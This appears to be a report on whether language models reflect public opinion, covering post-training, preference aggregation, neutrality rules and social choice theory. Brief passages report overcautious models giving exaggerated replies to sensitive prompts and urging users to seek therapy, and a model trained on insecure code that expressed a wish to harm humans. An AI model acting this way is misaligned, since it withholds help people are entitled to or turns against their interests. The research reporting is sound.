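Describing people in more detail doesn't reliably make a model's answers match theirs either. Taday Morocho and colleagues compared the answers of two small open models with and without a description of the respondent, covering up to eight traits such as age, religion and occupation. Across more than 70,000 pairings of an American respondent with a question, the descriptions brought no clear overall improvement. Most answers hardly changed, but answers got much worse for a few questions and some underrepresented groups. Prompting therefore seems less likely to give such groups their proper weight after training, although larger models may respond to descriptions better.

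### Places with less text

Most of these tests used American surveys, and Americans are among the people models' training data covers most. Models' answers generally match surveys from elsewhere less closely, as the gap between Chen and colleagues' American and international results suggests.

Ku and colleagues used a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after its 2024 elections. They gave three AI models each person's traits, 28 of that person's answers and the national totals for 14 other questions, and asked how the person had answered those 14. The best AI model, with no training on the survey, was right 52.1 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6 percent of the time, and a conventional statistical model trained on about 960 of the respondents was right 58.3 percent of the time.

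But the models did worst on Taiwan's central political question, which asks people to place themselves on an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China. They predicted the right answer 23 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for the statistical model, even though they had been given each person's answers on national identity and on the pace of independence and unification. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models give cautious answers on a sensitive subject. If so, models may be least reliable on the questions that matter most in a country's politics.

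Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 47 models answer a Lithuanian survey of attitudes to work, each playing the same 100 real employees. The best model did about as well as a simple statistical formula that generates imaginary employees from other people's answers. In five of ten product lines, the newest release did worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and in none did it do clearly better. The survey covered work rather than politics, but the result is a reason not to assume that the next release will match people's answers better. Greater capability seems to help more with estimation. In tests by Grief-Albert and colleagues, larger post-trained models made smaller errors in estimation but were not consistently better at emulation.

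### Could the models have read the results?

Pollsters publish their results on the web, so a model may have been trained on the same results it is tested against. Pew's 2019 survey was online years before developers collected the training text for the models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study. The survey that Gong and colleagues used came out in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. They think it unlikely that the data included the exact figures for each group, but they can't rule it out.

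*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation. It gave three models a survey's name, its date and a question, and asked them to recall the published figures or say that they didn't know. The models declined all 180 times. Naming the survey didn't make their estimates more accurate either. In one case, 3.9 percent of respondents had been victims of a crime, but the models estimated 8.4 percent without the survey's name and 10.1 percent with it, so they were not reciting the published figure.

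This is good evidence against simple copying, at least for those models and surveys, but it doesn't show that the models learned public opinion from ordinary people's writing. A model trained on hundreds of articles about polls may have learned roughly how Americans divide on taxes without memorizing any particular table, and could adjust that figure for a new question. *Marginal Fidelity* leaves this possibility open.

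If models estimate opinion well because pollsters have been asking people for decades, their accuracy depends on the polls they are supposed to replace and would probably decline if the polling stopped. The source of the models' knowledge hardly matters to someone who only wants a cheap estimate, but a dependence on polls would weaken the claim that people have already written down what they want and nobody needs to ask them.

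Testing models on surveys conducted after their training data was collected makes it very unlikely that they are copying memorised answers. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, publicly registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions in a local survey before anyone had answered them. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) used a survey of voters in Germany's 2025 election. Pollsters began it after Meta had released the Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute had published the training data for its Olmo models. In both cases, a model could still draw on older polls about similar questions.

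### New questions and changing opinions

A model that genuinely matches past surveys may still not match people's answers to a new question or at a later date. A 2019 survey recorded what Americans thought that year, while a model trained on text up to 2025 also learned from what people wrote during and after the pandemic. If the model's answers differ from the survey's, they may be wrong, or they may reflect later opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of several.

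*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared models' predictions with polls during the 2024 American presidential campaign, as opinion was changing. It used a dataset in which several models were asked almost daily what percentage of voters would view each candidate favourably, and checked their predictions against five national polls taken between July and October. All nine model versions that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated her popularity. The median prediction was about 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 predicted more than 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at about 5 to 10 points, and varied with the poll.

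Harris became her party's candidate only that summer, so most of the models' training text about her was out of date. But giving them web access did not consistently improve the predictions, so this can't fully explain the errors. The comparison is also imperfect because the prompts were about voters after the election, while some of the polls covered all adults during the campaign. The models are two years old, and the researchers used plain questions rather than trying to get the best forecast. Still, nine versions erred in the same direction, which suggests that consulting several models may not cancel out their mistakes.

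*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating how opinions change over time as an unsolved task. Suppose 60 percent of the town's residents supported the bypass when a model's training text was collected, and then its estimated cost doubled. The model might predict a drop in support based on what happened in other towns, but it would have little evidence of how much support had fallen in this one.

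Gong and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the size of GPT-4o-mini's error from only the wording of the question and the group concerned. The statistical model explained about half of the variation in the error on questions outside its training data. A pollster could then use the language model where the predicted error is small and interview people where it is large. The method worked only when GPT-4o-mini directly stated the distribution of a group's answers, because its errors were too erratic to predict when it answered as individual people.

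But these forecasts come from questions in one survey from one year. They can identify topics on which a model has usually been wrong, such as those where it misestimates conservatives' views, but they can't identify a question on which opinion changed last week. A local dispute like the bypass is harder still, because there may be no earlier polls of the town to show how large the errors tend to be.

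## How does training after the web text change whose views come out?

Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model, which is one that was trained further after learning from web text. Post-training has several stages, and different people make the decisions at each one, including writers of example answers, raters who compare answers, people who draft written rules, the company's managers and, increasingly, governments.

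### Example answers

Developers usually begin by training the base model on example answers. Training still reduces the error −log p on each token, so the model moves towards the proportions in the examples, but far fewer people write these than wrote the web text. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors wrote ideal answers and ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, according to *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025), a set of lecture slides. If 30 of those 40 would answer a question about traffic with a list of pros and cons, the model will tend to do the same, regardless of how people argue about roads on the web.

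AI models now write many of the examples used in post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute, an American non-profit, trained two assistants from the same Olmo 3 base model. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two models from Chinese companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the partly trained Think version and learned from another 2.2 million examples, some of them written by OpenAI's GPT models. The institute's assistants therefore picked up some of their habits from the post-training of other companies' models, and outsiders mostly don't know who wrote and rated the answers used in that training.

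### Who the raters are and what they are asked

The next stage is usually preference learning, which depends on raters' choices between pairs of answers. A survey methods course from AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, lists crowdworkers, graduate students, AI models, and specialists such as doctors and lawyers among the labelers of training data. Ordinary users also do some of this work. RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a screenshot of ChatGPT prompting a user to pick the better of two replies.

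Altman said in 2023 that he was most nervous about the bias of human raters, according to Eckman, Kern and colleagues in *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022), a study of misleading news, gives some idea of how crowdworkers can differ from the public. Of its 500 American raters, 247 were liberal and 146 conservative, and roughly 60 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. But they were judging news articles, and AI companies may recruit differently.

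In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) propose treating preference learning as a survey and holding it to the same standards. A pollster has to say which population the respondents stand for, what the question measures and how the answers are combined. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short on all three. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into a single label. The researchers also compare the process to content moderation, because the raters' choices help determine which answers users can get. They trace how practice has changed through OpenAI's public documents since 2017, and conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose preferences a model reflects.

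What raters are asked probably matters as much as who they are. A pollster asks a resident whether the council should build a bypass, whereas a rater gets two answers about the bypass and instructions for judging them. She may oppose the road and still choose the answer that recommends it because that answer explains the costs more clearly, so her choice reveals only a little about her opinion of the road. A company could hire a perfect random sample of the town as raters and still not learn what the town thinks.

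A labeller's choice may not be a stable judgement about the answers, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether such choices express real preferences. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that people's preferences drift while they are labelling, and that training compresses honesty, helpfulness and other qualities into a single number. The result depends on how that number balances them. *Helpful or Safe?* used other software to rescore 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons. Two general-purpose scorers matched the original choices 73 and 75 percent of the time, while a scorer trained to judge safety matched only 45 percent, less than the 50 percent expected by chance.

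### How preference learning counts the choices

To turn many choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, u, and that raters choose answer A over answer B with this probability:

P(A over B) = e<sup>u(A)</sup> / (e<sup>u(A)</sup> + e<sup>u(B)</sup>)

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater chooses A is 50 percent. If raters choose A 60 percent of the time, A's score must be about 0.41 higher than B's. Software searches for the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most likely. In practice, the software trains a second model, called a reward model, to produce the scores, which can also score answers that no rater has seen.

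The formula treats a 60–40 split as one rater's uncertainty, even though the split may come from two groups of people who are each sure of their answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the reward model lacks information that affects raters' choices, such as who the raters are, its scores rank the answers by Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others.

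Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about the lorries. Answer A recommends the bypass, B a lorry ban and C no change. Fifty-five percent of the raters rank them A, B, C, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bypass) | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B (lorry ban) | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
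| C (no change) | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers the bypass to either alternative, but the lorry ban has the highest total, so preference learning gives it the highest score. Developers then train the assistant to recommend the ban.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up. It also assumes the software can give each answer any score, with only a small penalty to stop scores from growing without limit. Real reward models have limited data and must generalise from one answer to another, so they follow the Borda count only roughly.

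This result depends heavily on the assumption about pairs. If the raters had never seen answer C, the bypass would have beaten the ban by 55 to 45. The bypass would also have won if C had appeared but nearly all the comparisons had been between A and B. The model being trained often writes the answers that raters compare, so the options it produces can affect which one wins.

Borda count is a respectable voting rule, and the ban may well be the better choice for the town, since nobody ranks it last. But a council that adopted this rule would have to defend it to people who wanted the bypass, whereas developers end up with the rule because of the formula they use to fit scores.

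Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. Suppose the bypass supporters realise that the ban is their main rival and falsely rank it last, giving the order A, C, B. The bypass still totals 1.10, but the ban falls to 0.90 and no change rises to 1.00, so the bypass wins. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users have more reason if they care about the subject and know that a company trains on their choices.

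Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that helps with college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose a paragraph about the grants takes one point of benefit from 80 percent of students and gives 20 points to the other 20 percent, who learn from it that they can afford college. The average student gains 3.2 points, but raters choose the answer without the paragraph 80 percent of the time, so preference learning removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also note that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, since it would give more influence to people with extreme views.

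One suggestion is to have the reward model produce a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can at least see where raters disagree. A test of this used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores with only the helpfulness choices, 77 percent with only the harmlessness choices, and 53 percent with both. The method detected the disagreement without information about which instructions each rater had followed, but someone would still have to decide what to do about it.

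### Why the answers become alike

When developers train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The assistant that does best under this combination obeys a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>score / β</sup>

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model recommends the bypass half the time and the ban half the time, and raters prefer the bypass answer 60 percent of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 1, the new model recommends the bypass 60 percent of the time and matches the raters. If β is 0.1, a common setting, training raises those odds to the tenth power, and the model recommends the bypass 98 percent of the time, even though raters prefer it only 60 percent of the time. With no penalty, the best strategy is to give the top-scoring answer every time.

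*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early Anthropic paper, reports that many of the project's models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive and advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Such a model might have told a resident who complained about the lorries to see a therapist. Anthropic attributed this to training too hard for harmlessness and partly fixed it by adding more prompts about helpfulness.

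Preference learning isn't always where most of the variety disappears, though. Karouzos and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models answer each prompt 16 times. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
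| Preference learning | −4 | −23 |
| Final training on tasks with automatic rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think version lost most of its variety while learning from answers by only two other models. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about values and controversial subjects, it lost 78 percent. The Instruct version recovered some variety when it learned from a broader set of examples, then lost it again during preference learning. Because the Instruct version began as a partly trained Think version, the comparison can't fully separate these causes, but it suggests that who writes the examples matters at least as much as who rates the answers.

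Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers on one coding test, 38 percent of the loss remained. An AI judge preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, although the assistants' stories were much more alike. But opinions about a bypass can't be sorted into correct and incorrect, so there is no comparable way to separate improvement from narrowing. Variety of opinion is also hard to measure. The Think version's answers to PRISM prompts sounded alike but contradicted one another, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that reflected a real range of views or confusion.

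Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all of Anthropic, offer another explanation for the narrowing in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and other AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. A user who asks about the bypass mainly hears from that character.

Their best evidence is that training a model on one narrow habit can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In experiments they cite, a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans. That makes sense if the model in effect inferred what sort of character would write such code. The same training didn't have this effect when the user's prompt asked for insecure code, presumably because following an instruction doesn't suggest a bad character.

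If the account is right, developers could change an assistant's politics without meaning to. Suppose they reward it for sounding patient, careful and well informed. If people who write that way on the web also tend to hold certain opinions about roads, the assistant could pick up those opinions along with the tone. That would fit Santurkar and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled liberal, well-educated people more than its base models did, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Grief-Albert and colleagues, who favour it, note that post-training might simply make answers less varied, with no character involved.

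### How many views one answer can hold

An assistant that always gives the same answer could still represent many people, if the answer describes all their views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. The paper distinguishes this from distributional pluralism, in which an assistant asked the same question repeatedly gives each answer in proportion to its share of the population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a suggestion that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because long replies typically include a few perspectives.

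*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many perspectives models' replies cover. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the reply at least 4 on average. A model's score is the average share of views that its replies cover.

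The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented. A model that covered only one view on each question would have scored 0.17. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would have raised the score to only 0.69, so consulting several chatbots would still leave many people out.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also weighted each view by how many people held it. On gun control, a reply that covers two of six views has an unweighted score of 0.33, but its weighted score is about 0.66 if two-thirds of the participants hold those two views. The models' average weighted score was 0.48. Fully satisfying only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only one of the eight models beat that. The replies often failed to represent even the most common view, according to the people who held it. This may be partly because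 large groups are mixed, and people who vote alike can still disagree about whether a paragraph captures what they think. The study didn't include base models, so it can't show how much of the shortfall is due to post-training.

The score also depends on which views count as reasonable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it matters who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that if the list of reasonable views is too broad, a model may create a false balance between a well-supported position and a fringe one.

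*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models' replies covered fewer viewpoints after users revealed their own beliefs. A resident who mentions that she hates the lorries may therefore get a narrower range of her town's views than a visitor who asks the same question without giving an opinion.

### What the companies' rules require

On contested subjects, developers rely on their own written rules as well as on raters. They often have an AI model judge answers against those rules.

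The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude, like a judge or a civil servant, serves people across deep political and moral divides and should show similar reticence. By default, Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If someone asks for the best case for a position, Claude should make it in terms that the position's supporters would recognise. The constitution also says that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should state plainly what the evidence clearly shows.

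The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models to assume an objective point of view. The models should describe the significant views on a question fairly and give each one attention according to the strength and quality of its support, so that fringe claims don't look better founded than they are. They should also generally agree to present any view on the spectrum when a user asks.

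These are sensible rules for an assistant, but neither set requires the model to answer as a population would. If 70 percent of a town wants a bypass for reasons of taste and convenience, an assistant that follows Anthropic's rules will present both sides without offering a view of its own. The user learns the arguments but not how many residents accept them, unless she asks.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested how well models meet this sort of standard. It wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with one prompt in each pair from the left and one from the right. For example, one might ask why the Democrats' health policy is better and the other why the Republicans' is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the model had answered both prompts equally thoroughly and readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet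 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic repeated the grading with a rival's model to check that its own was not favouring Claude. The test covers only the American left and right, and it measures how a model responds to users who take a side, so a model could score 100 percent and still lean one way when the user has not taken one.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used human judges instead. They collected 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues, based on real Reddit posts, and got default replies from five models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They also had GPT 5.4 write a separate reply arguing each side, and a balanced reply with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 Americans stated their position on four of the issues and rated one reply on each, without knowing which model had written it.

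On average, the default replies from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval from people on the liberal side. Grok's didn't, and leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On a few issues, most of the models' default replies leaned conservative. So Claude's replies can look almost perfectly even-handed on Anthropic's test and still lean liberal in this study. The two studies used different versions of Claude, but Anthropic's also tested the help a model gives to partisans, while this one tested what people on each side thought of its default replies.

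People on opposite sides often liked the same reply. Approval of the balanced replies differed by less than 5 percent between the two sides, on average, and was less than 10 percent lower than people's approval of a reply that argued for their own side. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant that most people can trust, but it also shows that people can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, so even a model trained on everybody's approval would not have learned everybody's opinions. Stray and colleagues define neutrality as the highest approval that both sides can share equally, and an answer can meet that standard whether the public is split 50–50 or 90–10.

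### What governments require

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers must not build into their models' answers. The order covers only what the government buys, but Stray and colleagues write that companies have responded by tuning their models against various neutrality tests, and a company that sells one model to everyone will probably not maintain a version with different political behavior for the government.

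Since August 2023, China has required any generative AI service offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values" and has forbidden content that undermines state power or national unity. A technical standard from February 2024 added numerical tests. Developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of them. They must keep another list of at least 500 questions that it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history and heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every political question, because it must also give acceptable answers about the political system.

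These two requirements differ greatly in reach and severity, but under both, officials decide which answers count as ideological or harmful, and neither uses a survey of citizens' views.

For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe a large number of political figures in each of the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions judged the same people by different values, and the American models also differed among themselves in how they treated progressive figures. The judgements also varied with the language of the question. This is fairly good evidence that developers differ, but it can't separate the effects of post-training from those of the text each developer started with. Waight and colleagues' work on state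 media suggests that both contribute in China.

A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how many views its models will include. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3, from China, covered more of Americans' views than any of the American models they tested. On the 15 most openly political questions, though, it covered the fewest, and OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most. On those same questions, the models that covered more views tended to be the ones that other Americans had judged more slanted. That pattern rests on only seven models, but a plausible explanation is that a reply setting out several strong positions represents more people than a bland, centrist one, while also giving every reader something to object to.

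### The case for steering

Defenders of post-training can argue that it doesn't corrupt a faithful reflection of the public, because the base model never was one. If a town is evenly divided over a bypass but supporters post more, a base model may learn that 80 percent support it. Moving the model away from that figure could bring it closer to the town's actual views. Post-training wasn't designed to do this and mostly doesn't, but there is no particular reason to treat the base model as the neutral starting point.

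They can also argue that an assistant shouldn't repeat whatever most people think. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A chatbot that matched public opinion then would almost always have disapproved when a mixed couple asked for advice about their engagement. Other people's prejudice would have been no reason to give the couple worse advice. Many people today would say the same about some majority opinion in their own country.

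This is a strong argument about how an assistant should advise people, but it doesn't apply to questions about what people think. A historian of the 1950s needs the 4 percent figure, however ugly it is. An assistant can report it accurately without sharing the majority's view. Post-training may even help it do so, since Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models were usually better than base models at stating how opinion in a population divides. A council would therefore do better to ask an assistant what share of residents want the bypass than whether to build one.

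The harder problem is who decides which majority opinions are prejudices. Chinese regulators, the White House and the companies would all say they are keeping harmful or biased material out of the answers, but they disagree about what counts as harmful or biased. Publishing the rules helps because people can then argue about them, and Anthropic has also experimented with rules that the public helped to draft. But written rules are only part of post-training. A resident can read that Claude is not supposed to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and can object if she thinks that is cowardly, but she usually can't find out who chose between two answers about a road like hers during training, or what instructions they had.

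## If everyone's opinions were known exactly, would there be one collective will?

Suppose developers closed every gap in the training text and undid every distortion from training, so that a model could reproduce exactly how each of the town's 1,000 adults ranks the bypass, the lorry ban and no change. There might still be no correct answer if the council asked it what the town wants.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

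The problem can arise with just three residents. A woman on the high street mostly wants the lorries gone, so she ranks the bypass first, the ban second and no change last. A dog walker who wants to save the meadows ranks the ban first, no change second and the bypass last. A shopkeeper who relies on deliveries ranks no change first, the bypass second and the ban last.

Now they vote on two options at a time. The bypass beats the ban by two votes to one, because the woman on the high street and the shopkeeper both prefer it. The ban beats no change, because the woman and the dog walker prefer it. But no change beats the bypass, because the dog walker and the shopkeeper prefer it. Whichever option they choose, two of the three would rather have another.

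The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that each voter has a favourite but the majority doesn't, and that the outcome can then depend on the order of the votes. If the bypass faces the ban first and the winner then faces no change, no change wins. If the ban faces no change first, the bypass wins. If the bypass faces no change first, the ban wins. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can decide the result without changing anybody's mind.

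With more people, majority preferences can still form a cycle. Suppose 350 residents share the first woman's ranking, 330 the dog walker's and 320 the shopkeeper's. Then 670 prefer the bypass to the ban, 680 prefer the ban to no change, and 650 prefer no change to the bypass.

### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn people's individual rankings into one ranking for the group, and set five conditions that each sound modest:

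- The rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

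With more than two options, no rule for combining people's rankings meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Borda count, which preference learning roughly follows, lets opinions about a third option affect how the other two are ranked. A rule that always adopts the shopkeeper's ranking meets four of the conditions but violates the one against dictators.

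Critics often attack the condition about third options, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argues the name is misleading. Whether American voters preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in 2000 shouldn't depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and it isn't obvious that a fair rule should ignore what voters thought of him.

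Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, extends one of Mackie's examples. A caterer will serve only one drink to five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians. There are six drinks to choose from. The business people rank beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. A majority prefers beer. The Borda count gives a drink one point for every drink that a person ranks below it, so coffee wins by 40 points to 25, which seems more considerate. But suppose the caterer adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka. The business people rank all four just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now wins by 61 to 56, leaving the theologians with nothing to drink, although nobody has changed their mind about beer or coffee.

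Other critics reject the demand that a rule work for every possible set of rankings, because people's preferences often have a structure that prevents cycles. Suppose the town is choosing a speed limit of 10, 20 or 30 miles an hour, and each resident has a favourite and likes the other limits less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting on such preferences always produces a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people on one side as on the other. With three options, preferences have this structure whenever there is an option that nobody ranks last. The dispute over the lorries lacks it, because each option is somebody's last choice. Discussion might create this structure, for instance by persuading everyone that a ban is at least tolerable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia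 of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to Arrow that a society needs a ranking only for the preferences its members actually have. On this view, a model that already knew those preferences would not need a rule that works for any others. But a council that picks the rule after seeing the rankings can choose the one that gives the result it wants. It also needs a way to handle next year's question, when the rankings will be different.

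### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority opinions can also conflict when nobody is ranking options. Suppose three councillors agree to build a bypass only if it would take most of the lorries off the high street and the town can afford it.

| | It would work | The town can afford it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | No |
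| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's views are consistent, but most councillors believe the bypass would work, most believe the town can afford it, and most believe that these are not both true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The council builds the road if it votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a general result about such cases. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of judgements from each person and always returns a complete, consistent set for the group. That rule cannot both count everyone equally and treat every proposition in the same way, so that the group's view of each proposition depends only on people's views of that proposition. A group can stay consistent by relaxing one of these conditions, for instance by letting the votes on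 the reasons override the vote on the conclusion.

The dilemma may matter more for a chatbot than for an election, because voters are usually asked only for a choice, while people ask chatbots for reasons too. A perfectly informed model could tell one resident that the town thinks the bypass would work, another that the town thinks it is affordable, and a third that the town doesn't think it would both work and be affordable. Each answer would accurately report a majority view, but a person who gave all three as their own opinion would be contradicting themselves.

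### Riker, Mackie and how often this happens

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded from these results that it is meaningless to call a group's choice the will of the people, because that choice depends on the voting method as well as on what people want. He imagined an observer, whom he called Zeus, who knew every voter's true tastes. In a passage quoted in *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014), Riker argues that even Zeus could not predict what the group would choose unless he also knew the voting method.

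His second reason was that people may vote insincerely or manipulate the agenda, so nobody can be sure that a result reflects real preferences. Perfect data would remove the worry about insincerity, but it would leave a model in the same position as Zeus.

Riker still supported elections because he thought voters could use them to remove bad rulers, even if the results didn't express a common will. According to Mackie, Riker's scepticism was close to orthodoxy in political science in the 1980s, although many voting theorists never accepted it.

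Mackie's main reply, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), is that Riker's paradoxes hardly ever occur. Riker had offered historical cases, many from American politics before the Civil War, in which he thought a cycle or a clever manipulator had decided the outcome. Mackie argued that in each case the manipulation did not happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding considers this the best part of the book, but finds Mackie less convincing on the theory.

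Later data mostly support Mackie. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head, and a cycle at the top means there isn't one. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025) examined 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Kurrild-Klitgaard describes a likely cycle, identified by Warren Smith, in Romania's 2009 presidential election, where polls suggested that Antonescu would beat Băsescu, Băsescu would beat Geoană, and Geoană would beat Antonescu. But Smith's analysis has appeared only online, and it had to combine separate polls because Romanian voters don't rank the candidates.

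Outside politics, Condorcet winners are less common. According to *BallotRank*, 74 percent of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had one, though ties in small groups may explain some of the polls without one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France, found a clear winner in 86 percent of cases but in only 37 percent of city rankings. In another 28 percent of the city rankings, at least one city tied with one or more others but lost to none.

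Elections usually have few candidates, and parties organise much of the disagreement between them. A question that anyone can answer in their own words has far more options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in its probability model, a cycle somewhere among the answers becomes almost certain as their number grows. This is less worrying in practice, because real opinions are not random and a cycle among unpopular answers does no harm if one answer beats them all. Still, evidence from elections with a handful of candidates doesn't show that cycles would be rare among the thousands of answers a model could write.

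Riker also argued, without relying on cycles, that reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, even when there is a Condorcet winner. He described a group of scientists who ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two voting methods chose one set of trajectories, two others chose a different set, and counting only first choices would have chosen a third. This also happens in public elections, though apparently not often. In two of the American elections in *BallotRank*, the official method eliminated a candidate who would have beaten every rival one-on-one.

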